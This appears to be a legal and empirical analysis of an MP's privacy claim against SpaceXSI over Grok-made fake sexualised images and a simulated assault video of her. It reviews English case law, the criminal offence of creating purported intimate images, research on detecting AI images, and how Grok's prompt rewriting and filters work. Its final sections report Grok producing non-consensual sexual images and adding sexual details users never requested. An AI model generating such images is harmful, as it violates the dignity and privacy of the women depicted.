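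These clauses cannot defeat Asato's claim by themselves, because she is not suing as a user and a contract between SpaceXSI and its users cannot remove her rights. At most, they show that the company told users the responsibility was theirs. An indemnity clause, which requires users to cover the company's losses, could also help it recover money from them afterwards. SpaceXSI is relying on a clause of this kind against Harwood, but its additional terms for Europe, which cover UK residents, exclude the indemnity.

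The terms may not have applied to the people who targeted Asato. Both 2026 versions exclude Grok on X, where users have to accept X's own terms instead. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, the version of X's terms that took effect on 15 January made users responsible for "inputs, prompts, outputs", while the previous one referred only to content they "provide". Users began asking for images of Asato around 11 January, so for the first few days X's terms did not expressly make them responsible for what Grok produced.

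It is also unclear which rules SpaceXSI means when it says it removed the images that broke "its terms". In January, X promised to remove posts showing non-consensual nudity or child sexual abuse, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. That promise would explain why a bikini picture might stay up, but not why the chloroform video, which contains no nudity, came down. SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy for its own service now lists "undressing or nudifying real persons" among violations of privacy. The version xAI quoted against Harwood also covered altering a real person's image to show them in a sexual context. If the company applied that rule to the pictures of Asato, it would have to explain why any sexualised ones remained online.

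## Can an obviously fake image breach someone's privacy?

An obviously fake image probably can breach someone's privacy under English law, at least when the image is sexual. Judges have applied privacy law to false information about people's private lives since the 2000s, so SpaceXSI cannot defeat the privacy claim just by showing that the pictures of Asato are fake. It is less clear whether the company can win by showing that everyone could tell they were fake. No English court has decided that point, and in most of the earlier cases someone might have believed the false information.

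### Whose reaction counts

The legal test starts from the person in the picture, whereas SpaceXSI's argument is about viewers. As Mr Justice Fordham restated the test in the High Court case *Joseph Alexander Mullen v Oliver Lyles* (2025), a judge asks how a reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities would feel in the claimant's position, facing the same publicity. A woman may reasonably object to people looking at a sexual picture of her even if they all know it is fake.

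The company can still argue that it matters whether viewers knew the image was fake. A judge has to consider all the circumstances, and a reasonable person might mind a picture less if nobody believed it was real. But obvious fakery would then be one factor among several, and would not defeat the claim on its own.

Judges usually work from a list that the Court of Appeal drew up in *Murray v Express Newspapers* (2008), a case about a street photograph of J. K. Rowling's young son. They consider:

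- who the claimant is, what she was doing and where
- the nature and purpose of the intrusion
- whether she consented, and whether the publisher knew or could infer that she had not
- the effect on her
- how the publisher came by the information, and for what purposes.

In *Saving ‘Souls’* (2026), Rebecca Moosavian, a privacy scholar at the University of Leeds, applied these factors to deepfakes. She thinks the lack of consent, the harm to the target and the sexual content would all count in a claimant's favour. The questions about activity and place hardly fit, because the events never happened. The last factor is awkward for claimants, since people often make deepfakes from photographs that are already public.

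In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), where a businessman sued over a report that he was under criminal investigation, the Supreme Court listed kinds of information that are normally private. They include health, nudity, the intimate details of relationships, political opinions and being a victim of crime. The pictures of Asato relate to several of these. But information on the list is not always protected, and judges expect people to take "a reasonably robust and realistic approach to living in the 21st century".

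### Why photographs get special treatment

The House of Lords, then the highest court, laid the foundations of the modern tort in *Campbell v MGN* (2004). The Daily Mirror had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was receiving treatment for drug addiction, and illustrated the story with a photograph of her in the street. The street scene was not private, but Moosavian explains that the photograph became intrusive because it was part of a story about Campbell's treatment. She sees a rough parallel with deepfakes, where a harmless public picture becomes intrusive once someone puts it in a sexual scene.

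A photograph keeps some privacy protection after it is posted online. In *Shah Tasmina Hussain & Ors v Shamimur Rahman & Ors* (2024), a young Muslim woman had posted pictures of her university life that were unremarkable by general British standards. The judge held that looking at them did not breach her privacy but sending them to her father did, although her claim still failed at the balancing stage. The fact that Asato's photographs are public therefore does not permit every later use of them.

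Judges generally treat photographs as more intrusive than words because photographs show more detail and people take them as evidence that something happened. An obviously fake picture of Asato proves nothing about her, but it still shows viewers, in detail, what looks like her body in a scene she did not choose. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), a judge assessing damages treated online image abuse as more serious than a written account of sexual activity, but the images in that case were real.

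Whether people have a right to control pictures of themselves is also unsettled. English judges have repeatedly denied that such a right exists, and Elton John failed to stop a newspaper from publishing a photograph of him in the street. The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to recognise one. In *Reklos v Greece* (2009), where a photographer took pictures of a newborn baby without the parents' permission, it held that Article 8 presupposes "the right to control the use of that image". English judges have quoted this passage without fully adopting it.

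Moosavian (2026) argues in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets* that the court will have to resolve this ambiguity to decide Asato's claim. If it follows *Reklos*, using her likeness without consent would be enough to engage her privacy rights, and how obviously fake an image is would affect only how much weight those rights carry. If it takes the traditional English view, she would have to show that each picture depicts something private. The choice would matter most for the pictures that are neither sexual nor believable.

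### False information can still be private

*McKennitt v Ash* (2006) is the main obstacle to any argument that fiction falls outside the tort. The singer Loreena McKennitt sued a former friend who had written a book about their relationship. The friend argued that Article 8 did not cover false information, so McKennitt should have sued for defamation over the passages McKennitt said were untrue. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a judge had to decide "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false" and should avoid being drawn into whether it was true. The Supreme Court took the same view in *ZXC*.

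Fordham explained the reasoning in *Mullen*, a dispute over messages accusing a man of sexual assault at a festival. Information about someone's health or sex life is private because it is nobody else's business, whether or not it is accurate. But he held that a lower judge had applied this principle too rigidly. Truth is often irrelevant at the first stage, but a judge may need to establish the true facts to understand the claimant's position, and truth matters more when privacy is weighed against free expression. SpaceXSI could use this flexibility to argue that obvious falsity is a relevant circumstance. Asato could point out that Fordham also counted mass communication as one, and that Grok posted its pictures publicly.

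The closest precedent on invented sexual material is the High Court's *P & ors v. Quigley* (2008). Mark Quigley threatened to publish online what he called a novella, which would depict a thinly disguised couple connected with his former employer in "unsavoury and fictitious sexual activities". Mr Justice Eady accepted that the activities were imaginary, but found that publication would cause distress and intrude unacceptably into an intimate part of the couple's lives. He permanently banned publication.

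This is very helpful to Asato, because Eady protected two people from sexual material that revealed nothing true about them and that its author had labelled as fiction. But readers often suspect that a thinly disguised story has some basis in fact, and Eady called the contents "scurrilous allegations". Quigley also represented himself, offered no defence to the privacy claims and did not much mind the injunction. Eady granted it without a trial, so nobody made the argument that SpaceXSI is making now.

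Other cases support the idea that the subject of false information matters more than its accuracy. The High Court (2008) considered a false online profile of a man named Firsht. The judge held that statements about his supposed sexual preferences were private information, but was not persuaded that statements about his whereabouts were. In *GYH v Persons Unknown* (2017), a judge protected a sex worker from false allegations about her sexual conduct and health. That case also involved altered intimate images, but the judge dealt with all the material together, so the judgment gives little guidance on such images.

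Judges decided these cases partly on the basis that people might believe the falsehood. In *Cooper v Turrell* (2011), the defendant falsely published that a chief executive had a brain tumour, and he had to reveal his true condition to his board and clients to correct it. That concern doesn't apply to Asato, because nobody will believe she is expecting quintuplets. But judges have also objected to false information because it draws unwanted attention to a private subject, which can happen even when nobody is fooled.

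Some lawyers doubt that the tort should cover falsehoods at all. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, lists John Hartshorne and Nicole Moreham among them, and reports that one ground for doubting *McKennitt* is that the book in that case mixed true and false statements. A speaker at an event held by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, said that false synthetic media attracts no rights in confidence. The speaker was discussing breach of confidence, the older claim from which misuse of private information developed, so the remark does not settle what the newer tort covers. The law firm Harbottle & Lewis takes a middle position in *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, saying that the tort may help where a digital replica shows private events or intimate scenes.

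### The *Neighbours* actors

SpaceXSI's argument about what reasonable people would understand resembles a rule in defamation law. Nothing public shows that its lawyers cite *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), but that case fits the company's argument better than any other English case on fake sexual pictures.

Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, actors in the soap opera *Neighbours*, sued the News of the World after it printed pictures from a computer game that showed their faces on the near-naked bodies of models in pornographic poses. The article's text made clear that the faces had been superimposed, according to *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd*, a case summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB. The actors accepted that the article as a whole was not defamatory, but argued that many readers would have looked only at the headlines and pictures.

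The House of Lords rejected the claim. According to a law report in The Independent, a publication has a single meaning in libel law, the one a reasonable person takes from reading all of it. The judges accepted that some readers would have looked only at the pictures, but did not consider those readers reasonable. If the same rule applied to privacy, SpaceXSI could argue that a reasonable viewer would take in the whole post, including the Grok account name, and realise that the picture was fake.

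There are good reasons not to apply *Charleston* here. Whether people believe a picture matters a great deal to reputation, but privacy also protects dignity and control over intimate matters, and someone can lose both even if nobody thinks the picture is real. Keren-Paz adds that the Lords decided *Charleston* before the Human Rights Act 1998 brought Article 8 into English law, and that they noted nobody had asked them to consider whether the pictures might amount to some new kind of civil wrong. The newspaper was also criticising the people who made the images and described the actors as victims, whereas Grok's posts were themselves the abuse.

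However, judges have already used the rule outside defamation. In *NT1 v Google* (2018), Mr Justice Warby drew on it to decide whether search results about a man's old conviction were inaccurate under data protection law, but warned against treating the two areas of law as identical. The same issue arose in the High Court in *Dale Vince v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2025), where a Labour donor complained that a newspaper had printed his photographs under a headline about a different, "sex pest" donor. The judge struck the claim out because Vince should have brought it with his earlier libel claim, although *Defamation rules are applied to UK GDPR claim* (2025), a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, presented the case as an extension of the rule. *NT1* is also an imperfect guide to privacy, because accuracy depends on what a publication means to its readers in a way that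 intrusion does not.

Even in defamation, not every sign that a picture is fake protects the publisher. The Independent reported, when *Charleston* was before the Court of Appeal, that an explanation may not undo the harm if it is placed where the average reader might miss it. The newspaper sued in *Charleston* had printed its explanation beside the pictures. Reposted copies of Grok's images may carry no explanation, so only the absurdity of the scene would show that they are fake.

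SpaceXSI could also argue that Asato's privacy claim is really a defamation claim. Judges can stop a privacy case as an abuse of process if its real complaint is about false allegations and the claimant is trying to avoid the rules of defamation. That would be hard to argue here because Asato complains that people used her image without consent, not that anyone believed something false about her. The company itself says nobody would believe anything false about her because of the images.

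### Should it matter that nobody is fooled?

Keren-Paz has made the most direct academic case against SpaceXSI's position, though he published it a few months before the images of Asato existed. He calls intimate images that a reasonable viewer would recognise as fake "known fakes", and argues "somewhat provisionally" that the people depicted in them should be able to sue for breach of privacy.

Keren-Paz compares private information to a gene, which can exist in several variants. If a gene is private, so is every variant of it, including those the person does not carry. Similarly, if a woman's naked body is a private subject, every depiction of it concerns that subject, whether or not it resembles her. The analogy explains why a false statement about someone's sex life can breach their privacy. Keren-Paz accepts that it is less convincing for known fakes, because a picture that everyone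 knows is false may be closer to an opinion or a fantasy than to a disclosure. Punishing people for such a picture could amount to censorship.

He answers that people have no general right to publish private material just because they are using it to express an opinion. He also thinks sexual images humiliate people precisely because sex and nudity are private, so the insult and the breach of privacy are hard to separate. Surveys of how people react to labelled fakes are also relevant here. But his argument is mainly about what the law should be. It also relies on the image being intimate, so it gives Asato little help with pictures whose subject matter was never private.

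Moosavian stays closer to existing law. A court would stop someone from publishing an invented written account of a woman's sex life, as *Quigley* shows, so she thinks it would be illogical to allow a realistic video of the same thing. She relies partly on the fact that deepfakes can mislead people more easily than text can, which does not apply to an image that misleads nobody. Her other reasons, that a fake video shows more than a written account and draws attention to the same private subject, still apply.

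Moosavian proposes in her longer chapter that courts wait until the second stage, when they balance privacy against free expression, to consider whether a deepfake is clearly fictional. This would protect art and satire, but it would not suit SpaceXSI, which wants to win at the first stage. The company would then also have to show that publishing the picture had some value.

### Free expression and a politician's privacy

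The European Court of Human Rights set out the main considerations for balancing privacy against free expression in *Axel Springer v Germany* (2012). They include whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is, how she has behaved, and the content and consequences of what the publisher said. English judges give the most weight to political speech, a lot to artistic speech, and little to sexual gossip. Eady saw very little value in Quigley's freedom to distress the couple.

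People may criticise how Asato does her job as an MP, and the Supreme Court said in *ZXC* that misconduct in a public role is not normally private. But public figures keep their privacy in sexual matters. Max Mosley, then head of world motor sport's governing body, won damages in 2008 after the News of the World published footage of him at a party with sex workers. The newspaper claimed a public interest because the party had a Nazi theme, but the judge found that it had no such theme. Moosavian concludes that a claimant's public status does not weaken her rights over sexual images, and that nobody could credibly defend non-consensual sexual deepfakes as satire, particularly if they confuse viewers.

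That may be too confident where the image is plainly a caricature. In *VBK v Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a painting that put a politician's face on a man in a crude sexual scene with Mother Teresa. The Austrian courts had ruled for the politician, and the European court held that their ruling breached the right to free expression. The decision helps SpaceXSI more than any English privacy case does. But Keren-Paz says it is unclear whether the court objected to any restriction on the painting or only to how far this one went. The case also concerned an artist's work, not a chatbot's response to a stranger's request.

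His example of Ayelet Shaked, an Israeli politician, may be a more useful comparison. In 2015, a flyer for a rock concert showed her half-dressed, wearing an armband that somewhat resembled a swastika. Keren-Paz regards the armband as fair comment, however vile, because people could honestly think her views fascist. He does not think the sexual content was fair. It had nothing to do with anything she had said or done, and such images put women off taking part in politics.

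Under the same distinction, Asato would probably lose a privacy claim over a picture that only added a swastika or a hammer and sickle. If the picture also sexualised her, the political symbol would do little to defeat her claim.

### The criminal definition of a fake intimate image

Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it a crime to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without her consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that she consents. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of her, but it can't consist only of a genuine one. It must also appear to show her as an adult and in an intimate state.

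The first condition is about what the image looks like, not whether anyone believes the event took place. An ordinary cartoon or drawing does not qualify, but a photorealistic picture of an impossible scene could. A defendant might argue that a picture posted by a well-known AI account does not appear to be a photograph, but that reading would seriously weaken the offence, since anyone could escape it by labelling the picture as AI-generated. The older offence of sharing intimate images similarly covers a photograph or film that "appears to show" someone in an intimate state.

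A bikini picture is a harder case. The definition of an intimate state covers sexual acts and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. These body parts count as exposed if only underwear covers them, or if whatever obscures them hides no more than underwear typically would. A bikini covers about as much as underwear, so a prosecutor could argue that it meets the definition. The defence would answer that people wear swimwear in public as ordinary clothing, and that Parliament did not mean to make every beach picture intimate. That answer is weaker for smaller garments. In one of the January requests quoted by 3PB, a user told Grok to replace a woman's outfit with dental floss, and the resulting image would almost certainly meet the definition.

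Section 66E shows that Parliament thinks a fake image can wrong someone even if it deceives nobody, though the section does not decide Asato's claim. But Parliament limited the offence to intimate images, so SpaceXSI can argue that the other pictures are outside the harm Parliament had in mind.

### Three images of Asato

The bikini picture is plausible, so the company would do better to argue that it is not private, since people wear bikinis in public and Asato is not naked in it. Asato has said that nobody could walk up to her in the street and strip her to a bikini, and that the picture felt as if somebody had "digitally stripped" her (Tomlinson, 2026, *Labour MP launches legal against against Elon Musk's AI firm*).

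Her answer is persuasive because it concerns consent and exposure, not what viewers believed. The exaggerated breasts also make it harder to describe the picture as an ordinary swimwear photo. A judge would probably find that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, though this is far from certain. If the judge did, her privacy should fairly easily outweigh freedom of expression, because a sexualised picture with no political content contributes nothing to public debate.

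The kitchen picture is the company's best example because nobody would believe it. If Asato is dressed, it is also not intimate under the criminal law. Pregnancy is normally a private matter, so on the gene analogy an invented pregnancy is still about something private. But English judges have not applied that reasoning to an invention this absurd, and might see the picture as crude mockery. Users could say they were commenting on her politics, although the picture seems closer to the old insult that women belong at home.

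Asato would have a better chance if the court considered the picture together with the sexual ones, as part of a campaign to humiliate her. *Campbell* shows that context can make an ordinary picture intrusive. A claim over the picture alone would probably fail unless the court adopted the *Reklos* right to control one's image.

SpaceXSI would find it hard to win on the assault video, even if every viewer knew it was fake. The video depicts Asato both in a sexual situation and as the victim of a crime, and judges normally treat both as private. It contains no nudity, but neither did Quigley's novella, which was only text. The video is also more vivid than any written account, and it uses real footage of her. A court could well find that it shows a sexual act, which would bring it within the criminal definition too.

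The company would have to persuade the judge that a video of an assault that never happened cannot intrude on Asato's privacy, because it tells viewers nothing about her. *Quigley* goes against the company on that point. When the judge weighs her privacy against freedom of expression, the company could argue that the video was a cruel response to her campaign against AI abuse. That connects the video to politics, but simulating an assault on an MP does not contribute to the debate about her views.

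## Do people know the images are fake, and does that reduce the harm?

Most people would probably recognise the absurd pictures of Asato as fake, but experiments suggest that many would mistake a realistic one for a real photo. Knowing that a sexual image is fake also seems to do little to convince people that it is harmless, though it makes more difference when the content is not sexual. SpaceXSI's privacy defence assumes that viewers understand that the pictures are fiction and that this understanding removes the intrusion, so evidence against either assumption weakens the defence.

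### Telling AI images from photographs

The best recent result for the company comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). Kim and Kim showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each, one at a time. Half were real photographs and half came from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. On average, participants classified 85.2% correctly. The AI portraits were made in July 2025, about six months before people used Grok to make the images of Asato.

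Some groups did much worse than that average. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about six percentage points for every ten years of age. The participants had also chosen to take an online test, practised with feedback, and knew that some faces would be fake. People scrolling through X have had no practice and are not looking for fakes.

Other experiments have produced lower scores. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult portraits made with the image generator Midjourney, and 165 users got 54% right, barely better than guessing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 lay people on the kind of photographs submitted in civil disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. Accuracy was 64.8% overall, but no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image (48.5%) and Flux-2-Max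 (51.0%). People may be better at judging images of bodies than images of damaged cars, but the gap between generators suggests that a score like Kim and Kim's could soon be out of date.

Those three experiments used images that AI had generated in full, whereas Grok altered real photographs of Asato. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, a 2026 study, came closer to her case by including photographs that AI had partly repainted. Its 153 participants judged single images and spotted 63.8% of the repainted ones. The figure fell to 56.2% when only the repainted area differed from the original photograph. Participants also called 28.4% of genuine photographs fake, so some of their correct answers probably came from general suspicion.

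This research is most relevant to the bikini picture because most detection experiments test how convincingly a model has rendered an ordinary scene, not whether people recognise an absurd one as fake.

*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) is an exception because the researchers varied plausibility directly. They tracked where 59 people looked in photographs with large or small AI edits, some plausible and some not. They replaced edits with visible flaws so that any difference in detection would reflect how well the edit suited the scene. As the title indicates, people can look at an edit without realising it is one.

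### What viewers could learn from the post

People who saw the original posts could also see the user's request and Grok's name in the thread, so they had more than the picture to judge by. The trend was well known by then, since requests had surged after Elon Musk posted bikini pictures of himself on 31 December, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools*. This context helps SpaceXSI's case even with the bikini picture.

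Other users' replies can also help people recognise fake images. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined a Reddit forum whose members work out together whether an image is real, and reached the conclusion in its title. It also notes that most experiments test people alone with a fixed set of images, unlike how people use social media.

But even an explicit notice does not convince everyone. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments in which some participants read a warning that the video they were about to watch had been flagged as a deepfake. Afterwards, 69%, 82% and 60% of the warned participants in the three experiments said they believed it was a deepfake. Most of those who believed this cited something in the video itself, such as a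 visual defect, rather than the warning. The videos were realistic and showed plausible events, so the figures would presumably be higher for a picture as absurd as the one of Asato in the kitchen.

Copies may also lack the context of the original thread. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed people whose images others had manipulated, though not specifically with Grok. One woman from a small town said that people share and screenshot such pictures, and that her mother had started getting messages. Another found sexual deepfakes of herself on a fake OnlyFans page. When she told a manager who followed the page that it was fake, he said he had thought it was her "side hustle".

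There is no public evidence of how widely copies of the pictures of Asato spread, or whether anyone believed they were real. People routinely copy pictures from social networks, and a company that publishes there can expect this. That weakens any argument SpaceXSI could make that it is responsible only for what Grok posted.

### How people judge labelled sexual fakes

Labelling a sexual deepfake as fiction does not seem to make people think it less wrong. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) tested this early on with a representative sample of American adults. Participants considered non-consensual pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful, and no less wrongful when labelled as fictional. In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing such a video to be as harmful as sharing a real intimate one. This suggests that people object to these videos not only because viewers might believe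 them.

The same research contains the best evidence for SpaceXSI. People thought a non-pornographic deepfake was substantially less wrongful if it was labelled as fictional. They were also more lenient if it did not show something inherently defamatory, such as illegal drug use. Kugler and Pace concluded that American law could probably deal with non-pornographic deepfakes only through defamation. On that view, Asato would have no privacy claim over the kitchen picture if it is not sexual.

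The bikini picture and the chloroform video fall between these categories because they are sexual but not pornographic in the usual sense. The study is also five years old, and its participants were Americans asked about videos, so a British judge would have reason to treat it cautiously.

In a newer study, *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia a full-frontal nude in November 2024 and told them that it was entirely AI-generated. They asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from a person's social media page, used an app to "undress" the person and posted the result on the same platform. That is close to what happened to Asato, although her images were less explicit.

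British participants rated the harm to the person depicted at 4.17 out of 5 for creating the image and 4.23 for sharing it. Across the three countries, men's ratings were lower than women's but still about 4. Participants saw a great deal of harm even though they all knew the image was fake, but without a group that thought it was real, the experiment cannot show whether that knowledge reduced the harm they perceived.

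*New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies* (Dolan, 2022) reports a study in which people perceived less harm from deepfake pornography when the victim was a celebrity or a man. SpaceXSI could argue that the same applies to a well-known MP. But English judges protect the sexual privacy of public figures, so the finding may reflect a common attitude rather than the legal position.

Some researchers go further and argue that the main harm comes from making and sharing sexual images without consent, rather than from deception. Mahr (2026) cites a growing body of this scholarship in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, also concluded that identifying intimate content as AI-generated "does not necessarily prevent the harm". Both are informed judgements about other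 people's research, so they add little evidence beyond the experiments.

### Can a known fake still change what people think?

A fake may also harm someone by affecting how others see her, even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in their experiments. In the first two, with 175 and 275 American participants, the video appeared to show a local official admitting he had taken a bribe. In the third, with 223 British participants, it appeared to show a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. All the people and events were invented.

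Among participants who had seen a warning and accepted that the video was fake, 54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments still relied on its content to conclude that the person was guilty. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which background noise drowned out the confession, and only 12% and 10% of them concluded from the video that the official was guilty. In the first experiment, people who had been warned about the fake also thought the official less suitable for public office than the control group did.

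Warnings did help. In the second experiment, 86% of people who watched the fake without a warning judged the official guilty because of it, compared with 47% of those who read a specific warning. This partly supports SpaceXSI's assumption that people discount what they know to be fake.

The influence that remained may also have a less troubling explanation. Participants were judging a fictional man, so some may have accepted his confession as part of the story, as they would in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested it.

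Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study with a similar result for politicians. It found that deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

This research would help Asato less in court than it first appears to. Viewers might believe a confession to bribery, but the pictures SpaceXSI left up may not give them anything to believe. The company could also argue that lost support is a matter for defamation law.

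### What the people depicted say

People who find a fake image of themselves know it is fake, but many are still distressed, even if no one else believes the image. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australians who had experienced sexual deepfake abuse and 10 who had committed it. One woman said she felt "really violated" and exposed. Others described anxiety, shame and depression, or withdrew from social media because they could not be sure every copy was gone.

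Some of the harms they described, however, depend on people believing the images are real. Several women feared that an employer would find the pictures and think they were real. Flynn and colleagues identify the strain of having to prove that an image is fake as a harm distinctive to deepfakes. That strain should largely disappear when anyone can see that the image is fake, so SpaceXSI can fairly say that an absurd picture does less harm than a convincing one, though it would still do some harm.

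The interviews with perpetrators suggest why a viewer's reaction may not show how the images affect the person depicted. Some described their actions as a joke, and one said he had thought "No one's going to get hurt". Another admitted that he and others had not really considered the woman's side because they did not expect her to find out.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants for their direct experience of this abuse, so the findings show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are. The interviews took place in June 2024, well before the Grok images, and the study does not focus on politicians.

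Asato's own account is the most direct evidence of how a woman in politics experiences these images. *Lowestoft MP Jess Asato suing Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok deepfakes* (Corbett, 2026) reports that she told the Press Association the feeling was "not quite the same" as being stripped in the street but "very similar". She has an interest in the outcome, and SpaceXSI's lawyers could question her about it at trial. But her account is measured, and it closely resembles what the Australian interviewees said. Such images may also deter women from speaking out in politics, whether or not anyone believes they are real.

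*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that women faced blame and social sanctions even when people knew the content was fake. Attitudes in Britain may well be different, but the finding shows that deepfakes can damage a woman's standing without deceiving anyone.

### What a judge could take from the evidence

The legal test is based on the view of a reasonable person in Asato's position, which no survey can measure directly. CARE's *One in four unconcerned about non consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports a survey, commissioned by the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, in which 25% of 1,700 respondents either accepted sexual deepfakes made without consent or were neutral about them. A judge would not treat that figure as a measure of how a reasonable woman would feel about such images, because reasonableness is a standard that the judge applies,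 and a common attitude can fall short of it.

The same caution applies to evidence that helps Asato. Eaton and colleagues' British participants gave high harm ratings, which suggests that her reaction is not unusually sensitive but does not establish that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The interviews with people depicted in deepfakes at least provide the perspective the law uses.

Detection scores are less useful, even under SpaceXSI's own argument. A judge can look at the pictures, and could decide that a sensible viewer would read the whole post even if a third of participants in an experiment would miss the edit. Expert evidence on detection would probably help only with the bikini picture, or with copies that circulated without the Grok account name.

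Kugler and Pace's study could help Asato more than SpaceXSI, because its results undermine the argument that nobody was wronged if everyone knew the image was fake. SpaceXSI could use the same study to argue that this reasoning holds for images that are not sexual. Neither side could rely on it for an image that is both sexual and absurd, because the published findings do not report that combination separately.

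With the court's permission, either side could commission an expert to fill that gap. The expert could show people the actual pictures, with and without the surrounding post, and ask whether they look real and how the woman in them would reasonably feel. If nearly everyone recognised the pictures as fake but still expected her to feel violated, SpaceXSI would have proved its point about viewers, but not that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

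## What happens between a user's prompt and Grok's image

To get an edited picture from Grok on X in January 2026, a user needed only a photograph, usually of someone else, and a short instruction. xAI's software interpreted the instruction, may have reworded it, generated the picture and posted it publicly. SpaceXSI's argument about prompts covers only the user's instruction, so its strength depends partly on how much of the finished picture came from the later steps.

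xAI does not seem to have published a full account of how Grok edited pictures on X. The main steps are clear from its guides for outside developers, its published system prompts and the posts themselves, but some of the details are inferences.

### From the tag to the posted picture

A user began by writing "@grok" and an instruction, usually under another person's post. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image.

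The software then had to fetch the photograph. According to xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, a developers' guide updated in November 2026, an edit requires a source image and a written description of the change. Developers supply the image themselves, but on X the photograph was already in the thread, so the software presumably took it from there. The guide also covers turning a still picture into a video and altering an existing video. It is unclear which of these methods users chose for the chloroform video of Asato, or whether both were available in January.

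A language model probably read the request next, because Grok also answers questions and its software has to tell those apart from image requests. *Grok 3 System Prompt* (Leaked System Prompts, 2025), an anonymous copy of instructions for Grok's chat assistant, lists image editing among the model's tools. The instructions are for an older version and a different product, but it is common for a language model to handle the conversation and pass image requests to a separate model.

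At this stage, the system prompt can affect whether Grok declines the request and how Grok words the request it passes to the image model. The image model may never receive the system prompt itself.

SpaceXAI publishes prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok account on X on the code-sharing site GitHub. However, the "no restrictions" line that Asato's lawyers cite may not come from the prompt for the X account. The American law firm Berger Montague filed its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI on 23 January for a woman in South Carolina. The complaint traces the line to a file whose name mentions the model Grok 4.1 but not X. The firm says a separate safety prompt banned child sexual abuse material but did not tell Grok to avoid deepfakes of women. The published prompts have not always matched the ones in use, as Willison noticed in 2025.

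An image or video model then generated the result. Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting* (2026) identifies xAI's image model as Aurora, which the company launched in December 2024.

Samad Badech, a computer scientist at Habib University, told Dawn that safeguards check both what users ask for and what the system produces. A prompt filter blocks a request before the image model acts on it, while an image classifier examines the finished picture and can withhold it. Berger Montague alleges that xAI did not properly filter prompts in the version of Grok on X. Filters catch only what their designers built them to detect. A nudity filter could let the chloroform video through, because the video contains no nudity.

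Finally, Grok's account posted the picture as a public reply. Users chose to make the request in public, but nothing in published reports suggests that they could check the picture before other people saw it.

### How rewriting a prompt adds detail

Image models tend to work better from detailed descriptions, but most people type short ones, so some companies have a language model expand the user's request first. In an April 2025 guide to an earlier image model, reproduced in Apidog's *Image Generations*, xAI wrote that "your prompt will be revised by a chat model". In the guide's example, the chat model turned "A cat in a tree" into an 85-word description for the image model.

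| Source of the detail | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| The user | A cat and a tree |
| The rewriting model | A 3D render, grey fur ruffled by a breeze, green eyes looking at the viewer, a thick branch, a suburban backyard, a sunny sky with a few clouds |
| The image model | Whatever the description left open, such as the exact shape of the branch and the position of each leaf |

The user got what they asked for, but the software added most of the details, including the use of a 3D render rather than something like a photograph. Rewriting could similarly add a pose, an expression and a setting to a request to put a woman in a bikini.

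Some evidence suggests that xAI still rewrote prompts in early 2026. Glama's *Image Generation and Edit*, a set of third-party notes for developers, shows a newer Grok image model returning a "revised prompt" with its picture. WaveSpeed's *X Ai Grok 2 Image*, a reseller's page for the older model, says a chat model may revise the prompt "lightly". xAI's November 2026 guide does not mention the step.

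These documents all describe the service for developers, and their examples of rewriting involve new pictures, not edits to photographs. An edit may need less rewriting because the photograph already supplies the person and the scene. The best evidence that xAI rewrote requests made on X is still Asato's summary of the defence.

If xAI did rewrite the requests about her, the rewritten text could show where a disputed detail came from. In the developers' version, the system sent this text back with the picture. If a detail in the picture is missing from the user's request but appears in the rewritten prompt, the language model added it. If it appears in neither text, the image model probably added it. Either way, the user did not write the detail, and both models belong to the company. An addition in the rewritten text would be easier to use as evidence, because a judge could read it. It is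 not publicly known whether SpaceXSI kept any such text from January.

### Sexual details that users did not request

McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) report in *Invisible No More* that Grok sometimes made pictures more sexual than users had asked for, producing a nude when the user had asked for a bikini or underwear, or adding sexual details such as visible nipples. They call this "chatbot-driven" abuse, meaning that the chatbot initiates it.

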